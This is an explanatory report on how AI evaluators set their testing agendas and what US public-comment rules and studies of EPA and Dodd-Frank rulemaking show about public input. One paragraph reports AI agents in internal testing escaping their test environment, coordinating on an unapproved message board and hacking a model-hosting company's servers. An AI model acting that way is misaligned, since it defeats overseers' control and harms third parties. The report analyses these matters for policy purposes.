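# Public input on which AI risks governments test for

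## What government evaluators test for, and how public comment works

In a government evaluation of an AI model, a public body runs or pays for a structured test of what the model can do or tends to do. The test might check whether a chatbot gives a beginner useful help toward a chemical weapon, or whether an AI agent (a model that takes actions on a computer by itself) can break into a network. Governments aim these tests at frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. No evaluator can test for everything, so each works from a testing agenda, a prioritized list of risks to test for. Officials and scientists have mostly drawn up these agendas themselves. An evaluator that wants outside views on its agenda is likely to borrow from the much older ways governments consult the public before acting, especially the American practice of inviting written comments on draft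 regulations.

### Who runs the tests, and what they report testing

The American evaluator is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement and standards agency in the Commerce Department. It began as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which Carvao (2025) read as a move from safety to secure innovation. By October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, though it is still better known as CAISI. It depends on voluntary agreements with developers and has no statute of its own, but in June 2026 a House committee advanced a bill to give it one, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press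 story published by ABC News, reported that the center had no permanent leader and received $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's funding.

That counterpart, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), also relies on companies to grant it access. The European Union's AI Office has stronger legal backing. It is part of the European Commission, which the EU AI Act allows to demand access to a general-purpose model, evaluate it and fine the developer. Enforcement is due to start in August 2026. The Office focuses on systemic risks, the Act's term for large-scale risks specific to the most advanced models. A code of practice lists the systemic risks that developers who sign it must assess.

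NIST says on its page for the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* that the center's unclassified evaluations focus on "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The center also examines foreign models for security flaws, covert foreign influence and backdoors, which are hidden behaviors that a builder plants in a system. It recently examined GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai.

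The British list was broader from early on. According to *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, the AI Security Institute tested in its first year for misuse in chemistry, biology and cyber attack; effects on society, such as how far a model can manipulate people's beliefs; autonomous action that might escape human oversight; and the strength of developers' safeguards. The institute said it looked for critical risks with the greatest potential for harm, using an international scientific report as a guide, and gave preference to areas where government has special expertise and where nobody else was already doing the work. It later added criminal misuse and social destabilization.

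The 2026 edition of that international report sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into misuse by people, malfunctions (including loss of control) and "systemic" risks from wide deployment, such as mass job loss. EU law uses "systemic" in a different sense. All three American examples are misuse risks, while the British areas extend to the other two groups. NIST's page gives no reasons for the American selection, but the word "demonstrable" accounts for much of it, because it favors dangers that somebody can already show over plausible ones that are hard to stage in a laboratory.

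### Why the choice matters

Tests cover only the risks that evaluators think to look for. The AI Security Institute builds its evaluations around particular pathways to harm, so even a good set of questions on toxic chemistry doesn't show whether the same model will work around its own restrictions. Even within one field, cyber security, the institute found that performance varied greatly between branches, so a low score in one branch could not rule out risk in another. Evaluators can test more broadly by giving an expert a loose goal, such as making a lot of money, and seeing how far the model gets. This takes skilled people's time, and testers usually try each scenario only once.

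In July 2026, OpenAI models in internal testing escaped their test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to a court complaint by the nonprofit Protect Democracy (2026). Two independent evaluation groups, METR and Redwood Research, reviewed about 1,300 transcripts and found that roughly 1,200 agents had coordinated on an unapproved message board and some 700 had taken part in the attack. A test of hacking skill might have shown that the models were capable of this, but only a test of how they behave when nobody has asked for an attack could have shown that they might carry one out.

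Evaluators also have little time. The AI Security Institute described three tiers of testing. Light, automated tests take one to two weeks, including time to check and write up the results. If those tests raise concern, a standard round with some manual work takes another one to two weeks, and a full round, with expert attackers and sometimes studies with human volunteers, takes several weeks more. Running all three tiers in sequence on a single worrying risk would take a month or more. Evaluators can test several risks in parallel, but only with more staff and computing power, and the institute concedes that studies with human volunteers cannot cover every domain of concern.

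When a government doesn't test for a risk, that testing is left to others, mainly the developers. The Federation of American Scientists argued in *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) that safety claims for AI systems still rest on tests run by the companies themselves or by vendors they select.

### The American pre-release framework

Much of the US testing agenda is now out of public view. On 2 June 2026 President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which told several departments to build a classified process for measuring the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. These are the only capabilities the order names for measurement. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The departments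 were also to design a voluntary framework through which developers could give the government up to 30 days with such a model before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order states that it creates no licensing requirement.

The White House finished the framework by early August and declined to publish it. The benchmarks and thresholds are classified, but the framework itself is not, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). Open-source developers mostly had no such preview (Stan, 2026, *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*). The nonprofit Protect Democracy requested the records under the Freedom of Information Act and sued on 1 September. Within two weeks it received a first batch of 132 pages, with nearly everything of interest blacked out (Marcus, 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework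 has been partly revealed*). By early November the administration had refused to hand over key documents despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

CAISI itself also published less over the same months. *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) says that in June the administration reportedly told the center to stop publishing reports on what leading models can do. The halt was not total at first, since NIST lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released on 16 June. By November, though, the Associated Press reported that the center had stopped publishing its research. Control of the center, which has a role in the framework, has moved too. In *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*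 (2026), Reuters relayed a report that three of the center's senior officials would answer to the White House's science and cyber directors.

People outside government therefore know that the process measures cyber capability, how long the access window lasts and who sets the threshold, but not whether the framework covers anything else. Protect Democracy argues that independent evaluators now working on the Hugging Face failure cannot tell whether the government tests for it. As a litigant, the group has a strong reason to stress the damage, but its point is hard to dispute. It also applies to public input generally, because people cannot tell an agency what is missing from its list of tests without seeing the list.

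Some of the secrecy is justified. Britain's AI Security Institute notes that working out in detail how a model could lead to harm often takes sensitive information about threat actors. A developer who had the exact test questions could also train a model to pass them. These reasons justify keeping test questions and thresholds secret, but they are much weaker for the names of the risk areas, which the institute published without apparent trouble.

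### Notice and comment, step by step

The administration did not have to consult anyone on the framework, though it would have had to for most binding federal regulations. Under the notice-and-comment procedure in the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, an agency first publishes a proposal in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal. The notice must identify the legal authority for the rule and give either its text or a description of the issues. Anyone may then send written comments, which the agency collects in a docket, the public file on that action. The Act sets no minimum comment period, but 30 to 60 days is common. For example, *Implementing the Freedom of Information Act and Privacy Act* (2026) proposed the first rules on public access to records at the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House office that later refused to release the framework documents.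 The office took comments until 15 May.

Once the period closes, officials read the docket and decide what to change. The final rule must be a "logical outgrowth" of the proposal, meaning that a reader of the proposal could have anticipated it. If the changes go further than that, the agency has to publish a new proposal and start over. If the final rule meets this test, the agency issues it with a statement of its basis and purpose, normally at least 30 days before it takes effect.

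The agency must answer the significant comments in that statement. Judges read this duty into the Act's requirement that agencies consider the comments they receive, and the Supreme Court restated it in *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association* (2015). The federal appeals court in Washington had defined "significant" in *Home Box Office v. FCC* (1977): a comment needs an answer if it raises a relevant point that, if true, would require a change in the proposal. Agencies don't have to answer speculation with no stated basis. The test does not depend on how many people made the point.

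Courts enforce the duty after a rule is issued. A person or company that the rule injures can sue, and a judge can strike it down as "arbitrary" or "capricious" if the agency ignored an important part of the problem. *Ohio v. EPA* (2024) shows how much one technical objection can matter. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had issued a plan requiring 23 states to cut pollution that drifts downwind and forms ozone. It set the required controls by looking at the states together and finding the point beyond which more spending would reduce pollution only slightly. Commenters warned that some states might drop out, and asked whether the same controls would still make sense for the rest. The EPA responded with a clause keeping the plan in force for whichever states remained, but did not explain why the controls would still be worth their cost. Lower courts then temporarily removed 12 of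 the 23 states from the plan.

The Supreme Court voted five to four to block the EPA from enforcing the plan against the challengers while their lawsuit went on, because they were likely to show that the agency had given no reasoned reply. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, dissenting, doubted that anyone had raised the objection clearly during the comment period. She also thought that the EPA's method probably did not depend on the number of states, because it rested on nationwide industry data. The majority did not require the agency to agree with the commenters, and a better explanation of the same plan might have been enough.

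### Requests for information and voluntary guidance

A request for information (RFI) carries no such duty. The agency publishes questions without proposing a rule, and it may use the replies or ignore them. NIST often posts drafts of voluntary guidance and revises them after comments, but it does so by custom, because the Act exempts general statements of policy. The Act also exempts military and foreign affairs functions. Most consultations by AI evaluators, including CAISI's 2026 request on AI agent security, carry no enforceable duty of this kind.

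A court would probably not require notice and comment for a testing agenda. In *Lincoln v. Vigil* (1993), the Indian Health Service had closed a program for disabled children to spend the money elsewhere. The Supreme Court held that courts generally cannot review how an agency divides a lump sum among its permitted purposes, and that the Service had not needed notice and comment. An evaluator that spends its budget on biology tests instead of manipulation tests is making a similar choice.

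The pre-release framework is a harder case. The online law journal Just Security pointed out that the president could not lawfully have made it mandatory without a statute, and he invoked none. But the Commerce Department used export controls in June to force two Anthropic models off the market, and OpenAI then limited its next release at the government's request. The Center for American Progress concludes in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the program is voluntary in name only. Courts have sometimes struck down "guidance" that an agency enforced as if it were binding, as the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., did in *Appalachian Power v. EPA* (2000). But the developers are best placed to bring such a case, and the largest of them saw the draft and need the government's goodwill. If Protect Democracy's suit for records succeeds, the public will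 be able to read the framework but will not gain a right to comment on it.

British law is a little stricter with bodies that consult by choice. Courts expect them to ask while the decision is still open, give people enough information and time to reply sensibly, and take the replies into account. But ministers set up UK AISI without a statute, and no statute requires it to consult on its agenda.

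The looser forms of public comment can be more practical because a full rulemaking often takes more than a year, while developers release new frontier models every few weeks or months. An evaluator that set its agenda through notice and comment would spend much of its time testing for last year's dangers. But the looser forms lack the pressure to reply that notice and comment creates, and that pressure is why the EPA's silence had consequences.

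### What a comment can supply

A comment can be useful to an evaluator in four ways. First, it can report a fact or threat the evaluator did not know about, such as an attack on an AI agent that a security engineer saw last month. One credible report is enough, and a hundred copies add almost nothing. The duty to respond protects this kind of comment best, since a checkable fact can easily be significant in the legal sense.

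A comment can also express a judgment about how much a harm matters. A father who writes that the manipulation of teenagers deserves as much testing as chemical weapons is not reporting a finding, and an evaluator's scientists have no special authority to correct him. But his letter is weak evidence of public opinion, because the views of people who choose to write in, known as self-selected input, can differ greatly from those of a representative sample.

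Ten thousand similar letters are also a sign of political attention. They show that an organization can mobilize ten thousand people, and perhaps that legislators will soon ask questions. The head of a $10 million center would be unwise to ignore that, but the letters don't change how likely the danger is.

Finally, public comment can give a decision legitimacy, meaning that the public has reason to accept it as fairly made even when they dislike it. Legitimacy depends less on what the comments contain than on whether the agency asked early enough, published what it received and explained its choice. An evaluator can earn some legitimacy even when the comments change nothing, and can lose it by asking for views and then not responding.

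Running through all of this is the difference between a factual question (how likely is the danger, and can anyone test for it?) and a question of value (how much should we care?). A rough formula separates them. The case for testing a risk grows with *p*, the chance that the model poses the danger, with *d*, the chance that a test would detect it, and with *w*, the weight people put on the harm, and it shrinks with *c*, the cost of the test:

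priority = (*p* × *d* × *w*) / *c*

Suppose, with invented numbers, that two tests cost the same and detect equally well, and that an evaluator scores each by multiplying the probability of the harm by its weight. The first test is for a catastrophe with a 1% chance and a weight of 1,000, so it scores 10. The second is for a smaller, more common harm with a 20% chance and a weight of 30, so it scores 6. If people turn out to care twice as much about the smaller harm as the evaluator assumed, its score rises to 12 and the order flips. The order also flips if an experiment lowers the estimated chance of the catastrophe to 0.5%, because its score falls to 5. A survey could justify the change in weight, but the change in probability requires evidence about the model.

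Government testing agendas mix questions of fact with value judgments. The AI Security Institute gives priority to risks with the greatest potential for harm. How much harm a risk could cause is a question of fact, at least in principle, but ranking risks by the worst case instead of the most likely one is a value judgment. CAISI's preference for "demonstrable" risks involves a similar judgment about how much proof of a risk is needed before testing for it. The public also mixes the two. Someone who worries most about engineered viruses may think they are especially terrible, especially likely, or both, and an evaluator that asks only which risks worry people most can't tell which.

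## Mass letter campaigns at the US Environmental Protection Agency

Most of the comments that US agencies receive on draft rules come from organized campaigns, in which many people send the same letter. The EPA gets a large number of these letters because its rules on air and water affect nearly everyone. It also groups and counts the copies, so researchers can follow what happens to them. An organization that tests AI and invited public comment on what to test would have to decide whether the number of copies should matter.

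### From template to docket

In a mass letter campaign, an organization writes a short letter about a proposed rule and sends its supporters a link. Supporters add their names and submit the letter, sometimes after changing a sentence. The letters in EPA campaigns averaged 223 words, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Are Agencies Responsive To Mass Comment Campaigns?* (2019), a summary of research at George Washington University. The average campaign brought in 10,487 submissions, but the median was 408, because a few very large campaigns pull the average up. Several groups often campaign on the same rule. When the EPA proposed a rule in 2014 on which waters the Clean Water Act protects, it received more than a million comments. About 90 percent were campaign copies, according to the political scientist Rachel Augustine Potter in Brookings' *More than spam?* (2017).

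Identical letters used to be hard to process. Garbow and McDermott (2014), in *Comments on Rulemaking vs. Democracy*, repeat stories of identical faxes tying up government offices for days in the 1990s. Both were then senior EPA lawyers, and they thought software had gone a long way toward solving the problem. The EPA now runs comments through a program much like a plagiarism checker. In the Regulatory Transparency Project's recorded panel discussion *Public Input in Agency Rulemaking*, Reeve Bull, then research director of a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, explained that such programs also catch letters that are about 95 percent alike. A letter with one edited sentence is therefore usually grouped with the unedited copies.

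For each campaign, the EPA posts one sample letter and the total number it received. If a sponsor delivers the letters in a single package, the agency posts the whole package, unless it consists of printed form letters or postcards. The Administrative Conference of the United States recommended similar methods to all agencies in *Managing Mass, Computer-Generated, and Falsely Attributed Comments* (2021). It also advised them to encourage people to sign a single comment together.

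According to *What Happens to a Public Comment After It Is Submitted* (Gehrke and Paz, 2024), employees or hired contractors then divide the longer comments into pieces, match each piece to the part of the rule it concerns, and group similar arguments. Contractors who know the rule less well sometimes misread a comment or file it in the wrong place. The EPA says it may use AI for some of the sorting and summarizing, but that people write the responses. The specialists in charge of each part of the rule answer each group of arguments and list the code numbers of the comments in it. If a commenter gives no evidence or reasons, the agency can simply state that it disagrees. Its lawyers also look through the comments for passages that hint at a lawsuit.

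If 50,000 people send the EPA the same letter asking for a stricter limit on mercury and giving one reason, the agency answers that reason once. It also publishes the number of letters, but its procedure doesn't specify how much weight staff should give that number. The agency advises commenters that the process is not a vote, and that one well-supported comment is often more informative than a thousand form letters.

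### Who organizes the campaigns

For the Brookings report, Potter examined 359 rules that the EPA proposed from 2007 to 2014 and found at least one campaign on 57 of them, or 16 percent. Advocacy groups ran three and a half times as many campaigns as industry, and their campaigns averaged 14,083 letters, compared with 6,556 for industry's. The Sierra Club, an environmental organization, ran 65 campaigns. In private lobbying, industry contacts the EPA far more often than advocacy groups do.

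In 57 percent of the campaigns, the sponsor wanted the EPA to finalize the rule as proposed. Another 30 percent wanted stricter standards, and the rest wanted a weaker rule or none at all. Forty-five percent of industry campaigns requested something specific about the rule, compared with 25 percent of advocacy campaigns. Advocacy letters relied on broad statements such as "I value clean air". Industry letters often didn't name their sponsor, and instead had the sender say something like "I am a poultry producer".

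*Where's the Spam?* (2019), an article in *Policy & Internet*, reports similar findings. It measured the length and complexity of the letters in more than a thousand EPA campaigns from 2012 to 2016, and drew on interviews with some of the organizations behind them. Organizations of every type ran campaigns, but the letters from regulated industries had more substance than those from groups that benefit from strict rules, probably because of what the senders know. A poultry farmer can tell the EPA what a reporting requirement would mean on the farm, while most members of an environmental group want cleaner air and have no view on reporting. So industry letters are more likely to contain facts the agency can check, though their senders have money at stake, while advocacy letters are more likely to express a judgment about how much the harm matters.

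In *Why Do Agencies (Sometimes) Get So Much Mail?* (2021), the political scientist Devin Judge-Lord searched for shared text in millions of comments sent to the EPA and many other agencies from 2005 to 2020 to identify the organizations behind them. One hundred organizations had mobilized more than 80 percent of the comments, and most of the 100 were public interest groups that lobby together. "Astroturf" campaigns, in which a business interest poses as a popular movement, were rare and appeared almost only in reply to a large public interest campaign. The letters mostly supported draft rules under President Obama and opposed them under President Trump, because the big mobilizing groups lean Democratic.

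These findings make it hard to use the letters to judge what the public worries about. The letters cluster on the few rules that the large groups choose to fight over. If AI testing drew similar campaigns, a danger that no large group had taken up would get few letters, however much people feared it.

### How often the EPA cites campaigns and does what they ask

Steven Balla, Alexander Beck and two colleagues published the main study of the EPA's response to mass letter campaigns, *Lost in the Flood?*, in 2020. They compared 1,049 campaigns from 22 EPA rulemakings between 2012 and 2017 with comments that arrived outside campaigns. They measured attention by how often the agency cited each comment in its published responses, and influence by comparing what each commenter wanted with how the rule changed between draft and final version.

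They did this for five features of a rule: how many businesses or facilities it covered, how many substances or activities it covered, how strict its pollution limits were, when it took effect, and how much monitoring and reporting it required. Each feature could go up or down, and all five counted equally. For example, a letter asking for an earlier deadline matched the outcome if the EPA made the deadline earlier.

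The EPA cited mass letter campaigns, but at a lower rate than other comments. Its final rules generally did not make the changes commenters requested, especially those requested in campaign letters. Balla and colleagues concluded that legal duties influenced the agency more than politics did, since the Administrative Procedure Act requires agencies to consider "relevant matter" and campaign letters generally contain little of it.

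An earlier version of the study, covering 21 rules, compared 720 campaigns with 417 comments from companies and other organizations, the GW Regulatory Studies Center reported. The EPA acknowledged the two kinds about equally often (81 percent of campaigns and 79 percent of the other comments), but it cited the average campaign three times and the average organization's comment 14 times. The final rule matched campaigns' requests 26 percent of the time and organizations' requests 42 percent of the time. Because the published article reports lower citation rates for campaigns, the similar acknowledgment rates shouldn't be given much weight.

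The gap in citations may be due more to the length of the comments than to the agency's attitude to campaigns. The researchers found that the EPA cited longer comments more often. A consumer group's comment on the Clean Power Plan, a rule on carbon emissions from power plants, ran to 16 pages of data and specific recommendations, so staff who had split it into excerpts would have had reason to cite it in many places. A letter of 223 words might contain one or two points.

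The gap in matched requests is harder to dismiss, but the two groups asked for different things. Campaigns by advocacy groups mostly demanded stricter rules, while regulated companies wanted lighter requirements or more time, and an extra year to comply may be easier to grant than a tighter limit. The EPA didn't consistently favor one side, since 18 of the 21 rules changed in several directions at once. Many campaigns also wanted the draft left alone, and a measure based on requested changes misses their success when the EPA publishes the rule unchanged despite heavy opposition.

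### Whether letters help a coalition win

Judge-Lord made a more basic objection to this research in *Policy Influence*, a chapter of a dissertation on pressure campaigns. The same organization often sends both kinds of comment. The Sierra Club's lawyers write a long technical comment while its digital team collects signatures on a short letter meant to add force to the lawyers' requests. If the EPA then grants a request partly because of the signatures, a study that compares the two kinds of comment will attribute the change to the lawyers' comment. Counting each organization's letters as a separate campaign can also count a single coalition dozens of times. The 1,049 campaigns come to almost 50 per rule, but an EPA rule rarely has more than two or three coalitions running campaigns.

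Judge-Lord therefore compared whole coalitions. Research assistants read comments on a sample of rules from many agencies, identified which organizations were lobbying together, and scored how far each coalition got what it wanted. Scores ran from 2 (the agency made most of the requested changes) to −2 (the rule moved the opposite way). The main analysis covers 228 coalitions, including organizations that lobbied alone. It estimates whether coalitions with a campaign scored higher than those without one, adjusting for the coalition's size, type, and position on the draft, and for differences between agencies and presidents.

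Judge-Lord found little sign that letters helped. In one version of the analysis, public interest coalitions that ran a campaign scored about one point lower than those that didn't. Private interest coalitions, mostly led by businesses, scored slightly higher with a campaign, but only 11 of them ran one and the difference could easily be due to chance. Whether a coalition supported the draft mattered far more. Supporters scored about 1.5 points higher than opponents, partly because agencies often publish a final rule that differs little from the draft.

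Two EPA rules illustrate the overall result. On the 2014 water rule, 15 environmental organizations gathered about 944,000 comments in support of a 69-page technical comment by the Natural Resources Defense Council. The EPA kept the protections the coalition cared about and added some, but did not act on its other requests, and the coalition scored 1. On an earlier rule about fine particles in the air, a coalition of three groups led by Earthjustice, an environmental law organization, ran no campaign. It won the main change it had backed, though with a delay it had opposed, and also scored 1.

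Some of the estimates suggest that campaigns begin to help at around a million comments. Judge-Lord suggests this is because only very large campaigns give officials new information about public demands. Very few campaigns reach that size, so the pattern is based on a handful of cases.

Letters might also influence an agency through Congress, whose members can threaten its budget or overturn its rules. When the Federal Trade Commission proposed the national "Do Not Call" rule against telemarketers, its officials expected the industry's allies in Congress to block it. Officials later told Judge-Lord that thousands of supportive comments had "scared off" those members. The next year Congress passed a law confirming the commission's authority. Pressure on Congress can also work against an agency. Undertakers and used-car dealers, who could complain to members of Congress in every part of the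 country, got Congress to make the same commission back down from rules on their trades.

The wider data only partly support this route. Rules that drew more mass comments also drew more comments from members of Congress, but the link was modest (a rank correlation of 0.24, where 1 would be a perfect match), and a controversial subject could attract both. The evidence that legislators' backing then helps coalitions win is weaker still. The chapter's summary says that coalitions win more when more legislators back them, but in its regressions each extra legislator is associated with a gain of about 0.01 points on the five-point scale, which is indistinguishable from zero. The "Do Not Call" case shows that letters can succeed through Congress, but this doesn't look like the usual way they do.

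### Which requests agencies grant

If the number of senders makes little difference, the kind of request may matter more. *When Will They Listen?* (Shapiro, 2013) examines 12 prominent rules from seven agencies, each rule expected to have an economic effect of at least $100 million a year. Agencies group comments by issue when they reply. Two research assistants used those replies to record, for each of 708 issues, what the commenters wanted and whether the agency agreed.

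Agencies agreed with commenters on 42 percent of the issues, which is more than many scholars would have expected. They agreed most often to clear up confusing wording, in 54 percent of cases. They agreed to 41 percent of requests for a looser rule and 35 percent of requests for a stricter one, a difference small enough to be due to chance. They agreed least often with complaints that they had exceeded their legal authority, at 14 percent. Shapiro thinks most agencies had already settled the legal question before proposing the rule, and many of the commenters were preparing to sue. The agencies seem to have expected lawsuits too, because their replies averaged 552 words when they rejected a legal argument, compared with 207 for other issues.

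In Shapiro's data, whether one commenter or several raised an issue made no difference to the outcome. Agencies did write more when several had raised it, 341 words on average instead of 154. This comparison is the closest the data come to a test of volume, but it doesn't test mass campaigns, because "several" could mean two and Shapiro left out four rules with more than 2,500 comments that would have taken too long to code.

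### What these studies can't show about cause

None of these researchers could observe what an agency would have done without the letters, and organizations don't choose their campaigns at random. Judge-Lord expects businesses to pay for a campaign mainly when they think it will help them win, which makes letters look more effective than they are. Public interest groups also campaign in fights they expect to lose, to show members that they are active and to collect names and donations. These campaigns make letters look useless or even harmful.

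Judge-Lord followed the same organizations from rule to rule, which removes the effect of lasting differences between, say, a rich trade association and a small charity. Public interest campaigns were still associated with worse results, but the drop came mainly from rules under the Trump administration, when these groups were losing often. The letters were probably a response to a hostile agency rather than the cause of the defeats.

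An agency that expects half a million letters might also write a stricter draft to begin with, and a comparison of draft and final text would then show no change. Scoring the text of a rule gives less weight to delays and extensions, which are easier for a campaign to win. Judge-Lord and Shapiro studied only rules that agencies finished, so their data leave out proposals that agencies dropped under pressure. These gaps could all hide real influence. Shapiro also raises the possibility that an agency asks for more than it wants in the draft so that it can give something up and look responsive, which would make the letters' influence seem larger than it is.

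The studies suggest that mass letter campaigns don't reliably change the text of a rule once an agency has proposed it, but nobody has shown that they have no effect. To test for one, an agency could give two groups of staff the same comments, tell only one group how many copies of each had arrived, and compare their decisions. An AI evaluator could easily do this with a testing agenda, since it would only need both groups to rank the same list of risks.

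### What the number of letters is worth

Agencies have a good case for ignoring the number of comments they receive, because copies of a letter add no new facts and the duty to answer a comment doesn't depend on how many people sent it. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau took this position after several campaigns, saying that a rough count might show how much interest a topic had attracted but that it had to decide on the facts and the law. Even Garbow and McDermott, who defend mass comments, accept that signatures don't make a group's analysis more accurate.

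This argument applies better to the copied text than to the people who send it. Some sponsors invite their supporters to add a personal experience, and a resident who inserts two sentences about a leaking storage tank has supplied a new fact. Software that treats the letter as a near copy could hide those sentences. An agency can avoid this by having the program extract whatever each sender added. The Center for Progressive Reform, a research and advocacy group, argues that using somebody else's words is a poor reason to dismiss a citizen's letter, since companies spend heavily on having professionals draft their comments.

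Garbow and McDermott argue the opposite, that the number of comments is itself information. A person without the time to study a rule can endorse the analysis of a group they trust, and the count shows how widely people value that group's position. Officials can also learn from it that an issue they thought narrow has a large audience. At the time they wrote, the EPA had received three million comments supporting cuts in carbon pollution, hundreds of thousands on mercury and other toxic emissions from power plants, and tens of thousands on nutrient pollution in Florida's waters. They also point out that the Administrative Procedure Act lets people submit "views" as well as data and arguments. And because software can easily group and count copies, accepting them detracts little from the review of technical comments.

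It is hard to tell whose concern the number of letters measures. Since 100 organizations account for most of the letters, a large number may mostly reflect a large mailing list. Some letters may also be fake, as the Federal Communications Commission learned when it received millions of fraudulent or computer-generated comments on its internet rules. Judge-Lord argues that people who care more are easier to mobilize, so the response still gives some indication of how strongly they feel. Polls often don't cover the details of a rule, so officials may have little other evidence of public opinion.

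Comment counts are most informative when the same sponsor has campaigned on different subjects. The Natural Resources Defense Council gathered 254,008 comments on the Clean Power Plan and 108,076 on the water rule. If it reached roughly the same supporters both times, climate change prompted more of them to comment, although the group may have promoted that campaign harder. The share of recipients who signed would be a better measure than the total, but the EPA's comment form doesn't collect it. Either figure would describe only the group's supporters.

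Officials still use the numbers in political arguments. An EPA official defended clean air rules before a House committee in 2011 by citing more than 800,000 supportive comments, about two-thirds of which came from campaigns. When President Trump ordered the first steps toward repealing the water rule, he pointed to opposition from farmers and ranchers. Potter suggests that Trump may have had in mind 47 campaigns, totaling about 27,000 letters, that had asked the EPA to abandon the rule. The environmental coalition had sent about 944,000 letters supporting it. If an agency hasn't said in advance what a count can affect, its political leaders can cite whichever number suits them.

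## Whose comments changed the Dodd-Frank financial rules

The EPA studies suggest that agencies pay more attention to detailed, specific comments than to large numbers of letters. Detailed comments are expensive to write, so an agency that ignores the number of letters may end up listening mostly to organizations with money. Financial regulation is a good place to check this, because many of the companies that comment on it are very rich and researchers can look up their wealth.

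After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 to bring banks and financial markets under tighter control. About 330 of its provisions required or allowed regulators to write new rules. Seven agencies wrote the rules, including the Federal Reserve and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees the stock market. A group of commenters could dominate the rulemaking by sending the most comments, supplying most of the technical argument, or getting the changes it wanted. Studies of business influence often measure one of these and draw conclusions about another.

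### Letters and meetings on the Volcker Rule

Dodd-Frank's Volcker Rule stops banks from trading for their own profit and limits their investments in hedge funds and private equity funds. Banks may still trade to serve their customers, and often the only difference between the two kinds of trading is the trader's motive. Regulators had to decide which trades to allow, and the banks had a lot of money at stake.

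In *Don't "Screw Joe the Plummer"* (2013), the law professor Kimberly Krawiec studied the period before the regulators published a draft. In October 2010 a council of financial regulators asked for the public's views and received about 8,000 letters. The council counted about 6,550 copies of a letter from a campaign organized by three advocacy groups, and described the other 1,450 or so as individual perspectives. Krawiec and three assistants read those and found another 766 that used the same letter with small changes, which brought the campaign's share to 91 percent of the total.

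The 515 people who wrote their own letters averaged 86 words each. Many were furious with the banks, and one wrote only "regulate". Krawiec found no practical guidance in these letters on how to define the banned trading. Banks, insurers, investment managers and their trade groups sent just 60 letters, but these ran to about 196,000 words, more than four times the total for the 515 personal letters. The industry cited statutes, court cases and data in support of a narrow ban, and companies in the same part of the industry made much the same arguments. Public interest, research and labor groups could write at the industry's level, with letters almost as long on average as the banks', but they sent only 14.

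The public again sent most of the comments after the draft rule came out. According to Fortune's *Volcker Rule comments* (2012), one type of letter made up 15,838 of the 16,488 that had been tabulated.

Access to officials was even more uneven than the technical letters. Five agencies published logs of their meetings on Dodd-Frank, although the law did not require this before they proposed a rule. From July 2010 to October 2011, financial companies, their trade groups and their law firms accounted for 93 percent of the contacts on the Volcker Rule. JPMorgan Chase alone had 27. Public interest and labor groups, the rule's two sponsors in the Senate and Volcker himself had 31 combined.

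Krawiec counted a joint meeting once for each organization that attended, so these figures overstate the number of meetings. An organization also gets less from a joint meeting than from a meeting of its own. The head of Goldman Sachs met the SEC's chair with only two other officials present, while four of the five contacts that labor and advocacy groups had with the SEC came from a single shared meeting.

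Disagreement within the industry could have given regulators another view. But hedge funds, which might have welcomed a rule that removed banks as competitors, asked regulators to let banks keep investing in hedge funds. Large investors such as pension funds, whom the rule's sponsors hoped to protect from conflicts of interest, mostly did not take part.

Krawiec's article shows a very uneven contest, but it covers only the period up to the draft rule and leaves the question of who won for later work. A review on Jotwell, a website where law professors recommend new scholarship, nevertheless places it among studies that find public comment biased toward regulated firms.

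### Tracing comments into the final rules

In *Inequality in Agency Rulemaking*, Carpenter, Dagonel and colleagues (2024) studied whose comments changed the rules across Dodd-Frank as a whole. They collected all 264,709 comments that the seven agencies received on rules issued under the act up to July 2018. They set aside comments from individuals, most of which were form letters, and matched 52,672 comments to about 6,000 organizations whose wealth they could look up.

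They measured wealth by the total value of shares for publicly traded companies and by assets for banks and nonprofits. They measured a comment's technical sophistication by counting how often it used terms from a dictionary of finance and banking, and its legal sophistication by counting its citations of laws and cases.

To measure success, they used software to compare the draft rule, the comment and the final rule. The software counted the words in every run of ten or more that appeared in both the comment and the final rule but not in the draft. Two people rarely write the same ten words in a row by chance, so a match suggests that the agency adopted the commenter's language or that both copied it from somewhere else.

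The highest-scoring comment, on a rule about rewards for whistleblowers, came from a law firm representing several clients, including the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby. The firm sent a marked-up copy of the SEC's draft with a 19-page letter, and the SEC adopted several of the firm's edits. But Occupy the SEC, an offshoot of the Occupy Wall Street protests, was also among the top five scorers. It pointed out a loophole that let banks' senior employees make investments the banks could not, and the SEC closed it as the group had suggested.

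Wealthier organizations were more likely to comment. Twelve percent of commercial banks commented on at least one rule, compared with 2 percent of credit unions, which are nonprofit banks owned by their customers, and 0.2 percent of other nonprofits. Credit unions that commented had average assets of about $675 million, compared with $183 million for those that didn't. The difference was smaller among publicly traded companies. The researchers estimated that a company worth $1 trillion had about a 14 percent chance of commenting, and a company worth $1 billion about 7 percent.

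Richer banks and companies also had more of their wording appear in the final rules. The pattern was less clear for nonprofits. Nonprofits with many volunteers were no more successful than those with few, so richer organizations' success wasn't simply due to their representing more people.

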